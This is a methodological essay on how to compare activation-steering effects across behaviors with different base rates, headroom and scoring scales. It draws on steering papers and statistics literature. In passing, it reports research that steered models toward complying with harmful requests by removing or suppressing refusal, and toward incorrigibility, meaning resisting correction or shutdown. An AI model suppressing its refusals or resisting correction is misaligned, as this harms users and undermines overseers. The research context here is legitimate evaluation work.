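# Comparing the Strength of Steering Across Behaviors with Different Base Rates and Scales

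## Why a change in percentage points does not settle which behavior steers better

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector (a long list of numbers) to its internal state, which shifts the output toward or away from some behavior. For example, the model may agree with its user more often or refuse more requests. The technique needs little compute or data, and researchers have tried it on dozens of behaviors.

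Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered one model toward 50 behaviors and concluded that success depends heavily on the type of behavior. Personality traits and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did well, while impersonations of public figures did badly. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, found it much easier to suppress refusal than to reduce hallucination or bias. The difference between scores before and after steering is not enough to rank behaviors this way, because it also reflects where each behavior started, how much room it had to move, and, often, differences in the instruments used to score them.

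### Making a steering vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called activations. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model that much of this research uses, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Steering relies on the observation that many behaviors correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these vectors.

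The most common recipe for finding the direction comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It works by contrasting examples, and Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a worked case. The behavior is a preference for quick rewards. A prompt offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. Braun makes two copies of it, one ending in the letter of the impatient answer and one in the letter of the patient answer, runs the model on both, and records the activations at layer 13 where the answer letter stands. Subtracting one record from the other cancels most of what the copies share. What remains should be the model's internal difference between impatience and patience. A single pair is noisy, so Braun averages over 250 of them:

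$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(x_i, y_i^{+}) - a(x_i, y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i^{+}$ the answer that shows the behavior, $y_i^{-}$ the opposite answer, and $a$ the recorded activations. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) also randomizes which letter stands for the behavior, because otherwise the vector might encode little more than a preference for the letter B over A.

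To steer, the researcher multiplies the vector by a coefficient $\lambda$ and adds it to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

A positive coefficient pushes the model toward the behavior, and a negative one pushes it away. Larger coefficients push harder, until the text starts to become incoherent. The best layer has to be found by trial and differs between models. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with coefficients of −1 and 1, and found the largest effects in the 7B model at layer 13 and its neighbors. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran the same kind of search on four models and chose a layer around the middle in three of them, but about two thirds of the way through in Qwen2.5.

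### What the scores measure

The simplest score is a rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behavior, with each response counted as a yes or a no. To measure refusal, Siu and colleagues gave models harmful requests, used a classifier to label the replies, and reported the share of requests with which the model complied. A lower rate therefore means more refusal.

Sycophancy rates are harder to compare because researchers have to decide what counts as an instance. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) puts a fictitious expert's wrong answer into a multiple-choice question and counts how often the model chooses it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) measures the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the user objects. Both numbers are called a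 "sycophancy rate", but there is no obvious way to convert a ten-point change in one into an equivalent change in the other.

A yes-or-no score can be too coarse for free-form text, so researchers have a second language model judge each reply on a numeric scale. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate replies from 1 to 10, Raj used a scale from 0 to 4, and Bas and Novak used one from 0 to 100. Using the same range for every behavior does not guarantee that the scores are comparable. Bas and Novak wrote a separate judge prompt for each trait, and Raj's rubrics also differ by behavior, so a one-point change in sycophancy may not be as large as a one-point change in refusal.

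The third kind of score is computed from the model's logits instead of its written reply. Before producing a token, the model assigns every candidate token a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. On a two-option question, researchers can subtract the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that shows the behavior. Tan and colleagues use this difference because it probably responds more linearly than a probability does to changes in the activations, and they summarize a vector's effect by the slope of the difference as the coefficient grows. Panickssery and colleagues and Raj convert the logits into an answer probability instead. The probability of one option against the other rises with the logit difference but stays between 0 and 1, while the difference has no upper or lower limit. Both scores measure only a one-token answer to a quiz question,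 which is a narrow view of a behavior like sycophancy.

How much the choice of score matters becomes visible where a study measures sycophancy and refusal side by side:

| Score | Behavior | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, Llama 2 13B (Panickssery and colleagues) | Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| | Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 rating, Llama 2 7B (Panickssery and colleagues) | Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
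| | Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| Judge's grade from 0 to 4, four models (Raj) | Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| | Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |

By answer probabilities, refusal is clearly the more responsive behavior. It differs by 0.30 between the two steered conditions, while sycophancy stays within 0.07 of its starting value and even falls slightly when steered upward. The ranking reverses in GPT-4's ratings, where refusal hardly changes and sycophancy rises from 0.26 to 1.26. The comparison is not clean, however, because the probabilities and ratings come from different sizes of Llama 2, with 50 test prompts per behavior in each. The ratings are also a bit odd because several averages are below 1 on a scale that supposedly starts at 1.

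Raj's grades avoid the mismatch because the same judge graded the same four models on both behaviors. Steering moved sycophancy in both directions, whereas refusal fell when steered down and also fell slightly when steered up. However, Raj had chosen the coefficients for their effect on two-option questions, within a limit on how much general ability the model could lose. Refusal's weak results in free text may therefore be due as much to the change of format as to refusal itself.

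### Room to move

The base rate is how often the unsteered model shows the behavior on the test prompts. For graded scores, the equivalent is the unsteered model's average score. Headroom is the distance from that starting point to the scale's floor or ceiling, whichever lies in the direction of steering. Once the score reaches that limit, moving the activations further cannot increase the measured change.

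Headroom depends on the direction of steering. The unsteered models that Siu and colleagues tested complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, so steering toward compliance could raise that rate by more than 95 percentage points. Refusal was the easiest behavior to change in that direction, although the two strongest methods delete the refusal direction from the activations instead of adding a vector. Steering toward refusal could lower the compliance rate by fewer than five points, which Siu and colleagues call "negligible headroom". They left it out partly for this reason and partly because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything. Someone who tested only steering toward refusal in the same models could easily have concluded that refusal is hard to steer.

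The same thing happens at the top of a scale. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. The models were already highly corrigible, so steering toward corrigibility changed little, and the paper instead steered them toward incorrigibility, which had a strong effect. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), which concerns a related technique, unsteered replies to exam questions already scored 4.9 for sounding professional, and steering added almost nothing. Scores for humor and emotion started at about 1.0 and rose a great deal. The ceiling does not seem to depend on the choice of judge, since *PERSONA* (2026) used three judge models from different companies to grade personality traits from 0 to 100 and found ceiling effects with all three.

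Reporting only the steered score, without subtracting the unsteered one, does not solve this problem. Bas and Novak report average steered scores of 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures, and compare them with the scores that prompting achieves. These averages don't show how far steering moved the scores. A chat model that is already agreeable and conscientious would score well on such traits even if the vector had little effect, while no model talks like Marie Curie by default.

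Nguyen and colleagues' results help separate the effect of the base rate from real differences between behaviors, because they steered a single behavior, sycophancy, from many starting points (five models with six prompt layouts each). In the best setting for each model, steering reduced sycophancy from 96.1% to 25.1% in Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, a drop of 71 points, and from 33.7% to 24.3% in the base version of the same model, which has had no instruction tuning, a drop of 9.4. Measured in points, steering worked more than seven times as well on the first model, yet both ended at nearly the same rate. Over all 30 combinations, the size of the drop correlated with the starting rate at r = 0.75. Some of that correlation is built in, since the drop is the starting rate minus the final one, but this dependence on the starting rate is also why the drop is a poor basis for comparison.

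Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the models reach a common end point because steering brings them into a similar internal state, one in which they defer much less to authority. A more mundane possibility is that the steered models were choosing at random. The questions had four options, so random choice would match the expert's wrong answer a quarter of the time. In that case, the practical floor was near 25% rather than 0%, and the base model's rate could fall by only about nine points, not the 34 that the scale appears to allow.

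### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A researcher uses one vector to steer a model away from sycophantic agreement and another to steer it away from harmful compliance, which means answering a harmful request instead of refusing it. Each condition uses 200 prompts.

| Behavior | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
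| Harmful compliance | 10 of 200 (5%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |

Steering reduces sycophantic agreement by 20 percentage points and harmful compliance by 3.5, but the larger drop does not show that steering works better on sycophancy. Harmful compliance started at 5%, so even eliminating it would have reduced it by only 5 points.

It does not follow that steering worked better on harmful compliance, or equally well on both. The counts leave that open, and three obstacles stand in the way of an answer:

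- Different base rates give the behaviors different headroom, so equally effective steering can produce a large change in one and a small change in the other.
- Different scales put the changes in units that have no common size, so the larger number need not be the larger effect.
- Different steering strengths mean that one behavior may simply have received a harder push, and equal coefficients do not rule this out: in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), the experimenters used 2000 on one model and 200 on another.

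The two behaviors in the constructed example are easier to compare than many real ones because both scores are rates. Even so, agreeing with a mistaken user and helping with a harmful request are different events, and a change of one percentage point in the first is not obviously equivalent to the same change in the second. The table also doesn't show how strongly the researcher steered the model in either case.

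## Deciding what "works better" is supposed to mean

Researchers describe steering as more effective for some behaviors than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, write that its effectiveness "varies markedly across concepts", and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) calls the variation dramatic. Such a statement can mean at least four different things. In the constructed example, where sycophantic agreement fell from 50% to 30% and harmful compliance from 5% to 1.5%, the behavior on which steering worked better depends on which meaning is intended.

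### Four claims in one phrase

A company that runs a chatbot mostly wants to know how many bad outputs steering prevents. In the example, steering prevents 20 sycophantic replies per 100 prompts that invite sycophancy, and 3.5 harmful replies per 100 harmful requests. To use these figures, the company also has to know how often its users send each kind of prompt. If harmful requests were ten times as common as prompts that invite sycophancy, steering would prevent 35 harmful replies for every 20 sycophantic ones. The test prompts must also resemble what users send, and someone has to judge how many sycophantic replies are as bad as one harmful reply.

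"Works better" can also mean that steering achieved more of the possible improvement. By this standard, steering worked better on harmful compliance, because it removed 70% of it and only 40% of the sycophantic agreement. A team deciding which problem still needs work might prefer this figure. Calculating it requires both rates and a defensible value for the best achievable score, which is not always zero. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, for example, it may be near 25%.

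Researchers who study how models represent behaviors usually care about how far the vector shifted the model's underlying tendency. This tendency is a continuous quantity, such as how strongly the model leans toward complying, and the score reflects it only indirectly. To make a claim about it, a researcher needs more than the rates before and after steering. They also need an assumption, preferably with some evidence behind it, about how the tendency turns into a score. Comparing changes in log-odds, for example, relies on one such assumption.

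Finally, steering may produce the same shift with less damage to the model's other abilities, which matters to an engineer choosing an intervention. Supporting this claim requires measuring the shift at several steering strengths and testing whatever the vector might damage. Raj collected data of this kind for seven behaviors. For each one, Raj chose the coefficient with the largest gain that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then tested that setting on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings chosen under the 1-point limit both improved the behavior and stayed within the limit on the new questions, compared with 72.7% under the 3-point limit. Estimates of damage made on the tuning data can therefore be too low. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares whole methods by the same kind of trade-off and finds that current activation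 steering does no better than prompting on either of the two models tested.

Measuring side effects still leaves the problem of scale. Researchers have to decide which change in refusal counts as "the same shift" as a given change in sycophancy, and they need one of the other three meanings of "works better" to do so.

Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give an example from outside AI with very similar numbers. In their simulated data, a mentoring program reduces the share of employees who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote employees and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site employees. Per 100 employees, the program prevents about four times as many resignations on site. But it lowers the risk of quitting by 76% among remote employees and only 30% among on-site ones. A logistic regression, which estimates the shift in an underlying inclination to quit, also shows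 a larger effect for remote employees.

According to Rohrer and Arslan, which answer is correct depends on the company's goal. If the company wants to keep as many people as possible during a pandemic, it should mentor the on-site workers. If it is planning for afterward and expects the high on-site quitting rate to fall, it should mentor the remote workers, because the estimated shift in inclination is then the better guide.

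### Why a ranking can depend on the scale

"Steering works better for A than for B" describes what statisticians call an interaction, in which the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. Here one variable is whether the researcher steers the model, and the other is which behavior the researcher measures. If steering lowers behavior A from $a_0$ to $a_1$ and behavior B from $b_0$ to $b_1$, the interaction is the difference between the two drops:

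$$(a_0 - a_1) - (b_0 - b_1)$$

In the constructed example, the difference is 20 − 3.5 = 16.5 percentage points. A difference of zero would mean that steering worked equally well on both behaviors when measured in percentage points.

Psychologists have known for decades that some interactions exist only on a particular scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment that tests recall after 5 and after 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall drops further in one condition, but this doesn't establish that people forget faster there, because the probability of a correct answer is only an indirect measure of how good the stored information is. Loftus drew four curves that could link the two, all of them rising, so that better information always means better recall. Applied to the same four recall scores, two of the curves imply that information decays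 faster in the condition where recall dropped further, one implies that it decays equally fast in both, and one implies that it decays faster in the other condition.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) takes a more familiar example from Loftus. On a 100-kilometer trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 km/h instead of 60 saves only about 14. Both are increases of 10 km/h, so whether the two changes are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or travel time.

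An interaction is removable if it would disappear when parts of the scale were stretched or compressed in some way that kept higher scores higher. Loftus concluded that if researchers know only that the score rises with the underlying quantity, they can interpret an interaction only when no such change would remove it. Knowing that the curve relating the score to the quantity is S-shaped, as it plausibly is for many rates, does not help, because an S-curve is steep in some places and flat in others.

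The problem is common. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that were clearly nonremovable. Another 42 were borderline cases, in which one of the effects appeared to be zero. They found no mention of the issue in 14 popular statistics textbooks, and only four of the 100 psychology students and faculty members they surveyed recognized a removable interaction.

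### The interval test

When steering moves two behaviors in the same direction, we can check whether their ranking depends on the scale by plotting the interval between each behavior's unsteered and steered scores on the same line. If one interval contains the other, the behavior with the larger interval moved further on every shared order-preserving scale. If neither contains the other, some order-preserving rescaling reverses the ranking.

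To see why, let $g$ be any order-preserving rescaling and suppose that A's interval contains B's, so that $a_1 \le b_1 < b_0 \le a_0$. The difference between the two drops on the new scale is

$$[g(a_0)-g(a_1)]-[g(b_0)-g(b_1)] = [g(a_0)-g(b_0)]+[g(b_1)-g(a_1)]$$

Neither bracket on the right can be negative, because $g$ preserves order. At least one is positive unless the intervals are identical, so A's drop stays larger for any such $g$.

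Suppose that neither interval contains the other. Any part they share adds the same amount to both drops and cancels out. That leaves one stretch of the scale that only A crossed and another that only B crossed. These stretches do not overlap, so a rescaling can expand either one enough to make that behavior's drop the larger. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) states the containment rule in a more general form, with a proof in an appendix by Geoffrey Iverson.

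A drop from 80% to 20% passes the test against a drop from 50% to 30% because it covers that whole range and also includes the drops from 80% to 50% and from 30% to 20%. The constructed example fails because its two drops, from 50% to 30% for sycophantic agreement and from 5% to 1.5% for harmful compliance, do not overlap. Suppose that every percentage point below 10% counts as ten units and every other point counts as one. Harmful compliance then falls by 35 units and sycophantic agreement by 20, which reverses their ranking by percentage points without changing the order of any scores.

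Published results can narrowly fail this test. Nguyen and colleagues' best settings reduced sycophancy from 96.1% to 25.1% in one model and from 33.7% to 24.3% in another. The larger interval does not contain the smaller one because the second model ended 0.8 points lower. A rescaling would reverse the ranking only if it gave those 0.8 points more weight than the whole distance from 33.7% to 96.1%. Failing the test means that the ranking needs a further assumption, which is mild in this case.

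The interval test also helps with the conflicting results in Panickssery and colleagues' data. Across the two steered conditions, the average answer probability ran from 0.56 to 0.86 for refusal and from 0.56 to 0.60 for sycophancy. Refusal's interval contains sycophancy's, so refusal's lead on this measure does not depend on the scale. The average ratings ran from 0.26 to 1.26 for sycophancy and from 4.60 to 4.62 for refusal. These intervals are far apart, so sycophancy's lead in the ratings could in principle be an artifact of the scale. Containment is weaker evidence for averages like these than for plain rates, because rescaling each reply's score before averaging can give a different result from rescaling the average.

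The rule changes if steering moves the behaviors in opposite directions. No order-preserving rescaling can turn a rise into a fall, so the conclusion that steering reduced A but increased B holds on every such scale. An effect of exactly zero also stays zero, but researchers can rarely establish that an effect is exactly zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues are especially wary of apparent zeros near a floor or ceiling, where small effects are hard to detect. The endpoints are also estimates, and Loftus notes that sample averages can form an interpretable pattern even when the true averages do not.

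Researchers can make a ranking more robust by matching the behaviors' starting scores. If both behaviors then move in the same direction, the interval covered by the one that moves further contains the other's. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend such matching for memory research, for example by giving each participant enough study time to recall half the list at the start. In steering, researchers could choose prompts on which the unsteered model shows each behavior about half the time. They should then measure the base rate again on fresh replies, since the prompts may have looked balanced in the first sample partly by chance. The result applies only to prompts of this kind, which may be a small part of what users send.

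### When the behaviors do not share a scale

The interval test applies the same rescaling to both behaviors, so it assumes that both scores are the same function of the underlying tendency. A rate of 40% would then have to mean the same degree of inclination toward sycophancy as toward harmful compliance. This condition is much harder to meet, and expressing both scores as percentages does not meet it.

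Suppose each prompt has a threshold, and the model shows the behavior whenever its tendency toward that behavior exceeds the threshold. If the sycophancy prompts are similar, their thresholds lie close together, and a small shift in tendency changes the model's response to most of them. If the harmful requests range from nearly innocent to outrageous, their thresholds are spread out, and the same shift changes the response to only a few.

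The difference can be large enough to reverse a ranking that passes the interval test. If the thresholds are normally distributed, a drop from 80% to 20% means a shift of 1.68 standard deviations of the thresholds, and a drop from 50% to 30% means a shift of 0.52. If the second set of thresholds were four times as spread out as the first, the smaller drop would be the larger shift, at 2.1 standard deviations of the first set.

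*Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* (Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in psychological tests, where an unbalanced mix of easy and hard questions can make the relation between ability and score nonlinear and create a spurious interaction. It also discusses a study of major depression that found an interaction between genetics and trauma in a linear model but not in a logistic one. Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that the same ambiguity arises even when the score is linear, if an unmeasured step between the intervention and the outcome is nonlinear. A steered model has many such steps because the added vector passes through all the remaining layers before it affects the reply.

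Without a shared function, a researcher can still say in which direction each behavior moved. They can also make comparisons within one behavior, such as between two sycophancy vectors on the same prompts, because both start from the same unsteered score. Claims about the observed scores themselves are also legitimate. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to the finding that older people forget more of what they learned over a week, as long as nobody takes it as a finding about the underlying process. Similarly, a company can count the bad replies that steering prevents without a theory of the model's tendencies.

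### Whether to compare across behaviors at all

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that a good metric must allow comparison across behaviors. A method that works on one behavior may fail on another, because each behavior needs its own dataset, the datasets differ in quality, and models may represent different behaviors in different ways. Practitioners need to know where a method is reliable, and many existing metrics don't show this. For instance, researchers who steered a model toward talking about weddings counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon", which would not work for an abstract behavior with no vocabulary of its own. Pres and colleagues also insist on comparison with the unsteered model, and propose a metric that applies one formula, based on the likelihood of prepared answers, to every behavior.

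The need they describe is real, and a common formula is clearly better than a separate word count for each behavior, but it does not guarantee that scores are comparable. Scores for two behaviors can have the same units and still move over separate stretches of the scale. A ranking by difference from baseline then fails the interval test, as the ranking in percentage points did in the constructed example. The two scores may also reflect the underlying tendency in different ways, even though the formula is the same.

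In *Same recipe, different curves*, bamdad, who develops the steering-vector testing tool steerbench, takes the opposite position and gives the rule "Never compare effect sizes across concepts." The formality score is a rough measure based on word choice that runs from 0 to 5, while the sentiment score uses a different scale. The post therefore compares the shapes of the response curves and the strengths at which they peak. As steering strength increased, the effect on formality rose and then reversed in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it kept rising until the text became incoherent.

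These conclusions hold up well. Whether a curve turns downward and the strength at which it peaks depend only on the order of its scores, so order-preserving rescaling changes neither, even if each model is rescaled differently. For word-based scores with no common unit, bamdad is right not to rank by effect size. As a general rule, however, refusing such rankings goes too far. It would rule out comparing a drop from 80% to 20% with one from 50% to 30%, even when there were good grounds for treating the two rates alike, and would stop a company from asking which vector prevents more bad replies.

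A middle view is that some comparisons are acceptable under stated assumptions. Rohrer and Arslan recommend stating how the scores relate to the quantity of interest and reporting the results on every defensible scale. The scales often agree when the rates are close to 50%. Such agreement makes a ranking more credible, but Garcia-Marques and colleagues caution that it is not conclusive, because nobody can try every possible scale.

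*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) follows something like this middle course. One judge model scored 67 behaviors from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues compared the total change in score over each behavior's usable range of steering strengths, and only within the same model. They decided against comparing raw slopes (the change in score per unit of steering strength) because the behaviors tolerated different ranges of strength before the text degenerated. This is more careful than ranking raw slopes, and using a single judge and a single scale at least makes a common function more plausible. But a total change of one point could take a behavior from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4, and because those intervals do not overlap, a different scale could make either change the larger one. A reader would need the scores at both ends of each range to check whether a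 ranking of the totals depends on the scale.

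## Measuring change in a yes/no behavior: differences, ratios and share of headroom

When a researcher scores each reply as a yes or a no, every behavior has an unsteered rate $p_0$ and a steered rate $p_1$. An effect measure is a formula that combines them into one number. Four common measures give conflicting rankings of the two behaviors in the constructed example, where steering lowered sycophantic agreement from 50% to 30% and harmful compliance from 5% to 1.5%.

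### Four measures from the same counts

The risk difference, $p_1 - p_0$, is the change in percentage points. (The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is often a death or an illness.) The risk ratio, $p_1/p_0$, is the steered rate as a fraction of the unsteered one, so 1 means no change and 0 means that the behavior disappeared. The share of headroom closed compares the change with the largest change possible:

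$$\text{share}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{L-p_0}$$

Here $L$ is the best achievable rate in the direction of steering. If the aim is to eliminate a behavior and a rate of zero is achievable, the share of headroom equals one minus the risk ratio.

Cohen's h, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen popularized, is a difference between two rates on a stretched scale:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_0}$$

The stretching is strongest near 0% and 100%. A 20-point drop from 50% to 30% has an absolute h of 0.41, while a 20-point drop from 25% to 5% has an absolute h of 0.60.

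| Measure | Sycophantic agreement | Harmful compliance | Larger effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −20 points | −3.5 points | Sycophantic agreement |
| Risk ratio | 0.60 | 0.30 | Harmful compliance |
| Share of headroom closed | 40% | 70% | Harmful compliance |
| Cohen's h (size) | 0.41 | 0.21 | Sycophantic agreement |

The risk difference is the number of bad replies steering prevents per 100 test prompts, which is what the chatbot company wants to know. Its inverse is sometimes easier to picture. The company has to steer 5 replies to prevent one sycophantic reply, and about 29 to prevent one harmful one. The risk ratio is the fraction of bad replies that remain, and the share of headroom is the fraction of the possible improvement that steering achieved. When the target is zero, the share is one minus the risk ratio, so their agreement in the table should not count as two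 separate pieces of evidence that steering has a stronger effect on harmful compliance.

Cohen's h measures how easily an experiment could detect the change. Chance variation in an observed rate is largest near 50% and smaller toward the ends. The arcsine transformation evens this out, so detecting a given h takes roughly the same number of prompts at any base rate, which makes h useful for planning an experiment. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Cohen advised researchers to avoid these labels if their field has a better guide. But h does not remove the headroom problem. Eliminating harmful compliance would give an h of only 0.45, barely more than the h for the 40% reduction in sycophantic agreement.

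These measures can conflict only because the example fails the interval test. The risk difference compares the rates directly, h compares them after an arcsine transformation, and the risk ratio in effect compares their logarithms. All three scales preserve order, so if one behavior's interval contained the other's, these measures and the share with a target of zero would have to agree.

Another weakness of the risk ratio is that it depends on which outcome the researcher counts. If the table listed good replies instead of bad ones, replies without sycophantic agreement would rise from 50% to 70%, a ratio of 1.40, and replies without harmful compliance would rise from 95% to 98.5%, a ratio of 1.04. Sycophancy would then show the larger change. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, which deals with the choice of measure in medical trials, call the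 ratio computed from good outcomes the survival ratio. Relabeling changes only the sign of the risk difference and of h. It doesn't change the share of headroom, since for harmful compliance 3.5 of the 5 available points is still 70%.

### Headroom in SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues use the share of headroom as the main metric of their benchmark, SteeringSafety. They orient the score $y_d$ on each dataset $d$ so that successful steering raises it toward 1, and average over the set $P$ of datasets that test the target behavior:

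$$\text{Effectiveness}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\frac{y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d}{1-y_d}$$

They divide the gain by the remaining headroom because, they argue, a few points are harder to gain when the score is already high. This gives more credit to gains at high scores, which they say makes different steering methods comparable on the same behavior.

They deliberately measure side effects in raw units, without dividing by headroom. Their measure, entanglement, is the square root of the average squared change on all the other datasets. Dividing by headroom would make a one-point change from a baseline of 99% count as much as a 100-point change from a baseline of zero. That is a good reason to use raw units, but it also applies to the target behavior, where they do divide by headroom.

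By this metric, steering worked best on refusal, which they steered only toward compliance. The two strongest methods closed more than half of the headroom in every model except Gemma 2 2B. Reductions in bias stayed below 20%, and results for hallucination varied widely between models. In the caption of their main chart, they advise "caution" in comparing behaviors directly, because baselines and headroom differ.

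The caution is warranted. Refusal had more than 95 points of headroom, so its share was almost the same as the raw difference. On a bias test with 90% unsteered accuracy, a gain of only two points closes 20% of the headroom. Siu and colleagues suggest that the figures for bias are low because the baselines were already high. But dividing by headroom was supposed to adjust for that, so their explanation makes sense only if the last few errors are harder to correct than the earlier ones. In that case, the adjustment is too small.

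The interval test supports part of their ranking. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with harmful requests started below 5%, and the strongest method raised it to 79.5% on the validation prompts, which Siu and colleagues used to choose settings. Two methods of steering against one type of hallucination (claims with no support in the prompt or the training data) improved factual accuracy by "roughly 50% over baseline". This must be a relative increase, because one of those methods reached only 11.5% on the validation prompts. The baseline was therefore probably near 8%, and the gain closed about 4% of the headroom. Refusal's interval contains this one, so refusal's lead over this type of hallucination holds on any scale, provided that both scores use the same one. Refusal's lead over bias depends on the scale chosen, because steered accuracy on one bias test reached 94.9%, which is outside refusal's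 interval.

Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement to find the methods with the best trade-off. This ratio mixes units, because effectiveness is a share of headroom and entanglement is a raw change. A two-point gain from a baseline of 90% adds 0.20 to the numerator, whereas a two-point side effect counts as 0.02 in the denominator. A high baseline can therefore inflate the ratio. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best method for bias had only a small effect on bias, yet its ratio was 8.37, compared with 4.62 for one of the two strongest methods on refusal.

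SteeringSafety cannot show whether sycophancy or refusal is easier to steer. It reports changes in refusal as shares of headroom but changes in sycophancy in raw points, because it measures sycophancy only as a side effect of steering something else.

### When little headroom is left

If an unsteered model answers 95 of 100 prompts correctly, only five errors remain, so one changed answer equals 20% of the headroom. If steering lowers the score to 85%, the share is −200%. At a baseline of 100%, the share is undefined because the headroom is zero.

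As a share of headroom, gains can't exceed 100% unless the chosen limit is wrong, but losses can, and this distorts averages. Suppose steering raises a behavior's score from 50% to 80% on one dataset, closing 60% of the headroom, and lowers it from 95% to 85% on another, a share of −200%. The average change is a gain of 10 points, but the average share of headroom is −70%, so a researcher would report success with the first measure and serious harm with the second.

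Physics teachers have met the same problem. In 1998 the education researcher Richard Hake proposed what is now called the normalized gain, the rise in a class's average test score divided by the rise that was still possible (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016, *Normalized gain*). Some researchers calculate it for each student and then average the results. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, note that with this method a student with a high first score can have a gain as low as about −32 (−3,200%), and a few such students can pull down the average for a whole class.

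One fix, which Marx and Cummings call normalized change, divides a gain by the room to rise and a loss by the room to fall. The drop from 95% to 85% then scores about −11%. This keeps every score between −100% and 100%, but it biases the average upward when the baseline is near 100%. Suppose the baseline is 95%, steering has no real effect, and chance moves one answer in 100. The score is +20% if that answer improves and −1% if it gets worse, so averaged over many experiments, useless steering would appear to help.

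Calculating a single share from the pooled rates is safer than averaging separate shares. Navarrete, Giaconi and colleagues (2024) defend Hake's measure in *Another reason why normalized gain should continue to be used* and find that measurement error biases the average of individual gains but not the gain calculated from class averages. Pooling doesn't help if the overall rate is itself close to the limit. Burkholder and colleagues argued that even class gains have no meaningful mean because the tails of their distribution are too heavy, but Coletta (2023) disagreed in *Evidence for a normal distribution of normalized gains*.

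### Dividing by the full range

An early benchmark for steering with prompts rather than vectors seems at first to use headroom as well. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) put statements such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work" into a model's instructions, then asked yes-or-no questions to see how far its personality had shifted. Since models start from different baselines, they defined a model's steering capacity as its headroom, the distance from its unsteered behavior to the most extreme behavior possible in the chosen direction. They describe their steerability indices as the extent of steering relative to this capacity.

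Their formula does something else. For steering in the positive direction, it is

$$\gamma^{+}=\frac{W(p,\hat p^{+})-W(p_k,\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of scores without steering, $p_k$ the distribution after adding $k$ statements, and $\hat p^{+}$ and $\hat p^{-}$ the two extremes. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to become another. The numerator is the reduction in the distance to the positive extreme. The denominator is the distance between the two extremes, which is the full range of the scale and not the capacity.

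If we replace each distribution with a single rate and set the extremes at 0 and 1, the index becomes $(1-p_0)-(1-p_1)$, or $p_1-p_0$, which is the risk difference. A model that moves from 95% to 100% uses all its capacity but scores only 0.05. Dividing by the full range keeps the index between −1 and 1, which avoids the −200% problem, but the index still depends on the baseline.

This affects one of the benchmark's main findings, that models are easier to steer in the negative direction than in the positive. With a single steering statement, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. If its unsteered scores had averaged 0.7, it would have closed 73% of the positive headroom and 80% of the negative headroom, and most of the asymmetry would be gone. The 0.7 is hypothetical, but Miehling and colleagues report that baselines are often skewed and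 that some lie almost at one end of the scale.

### Does the share remove the effect of the base rate?

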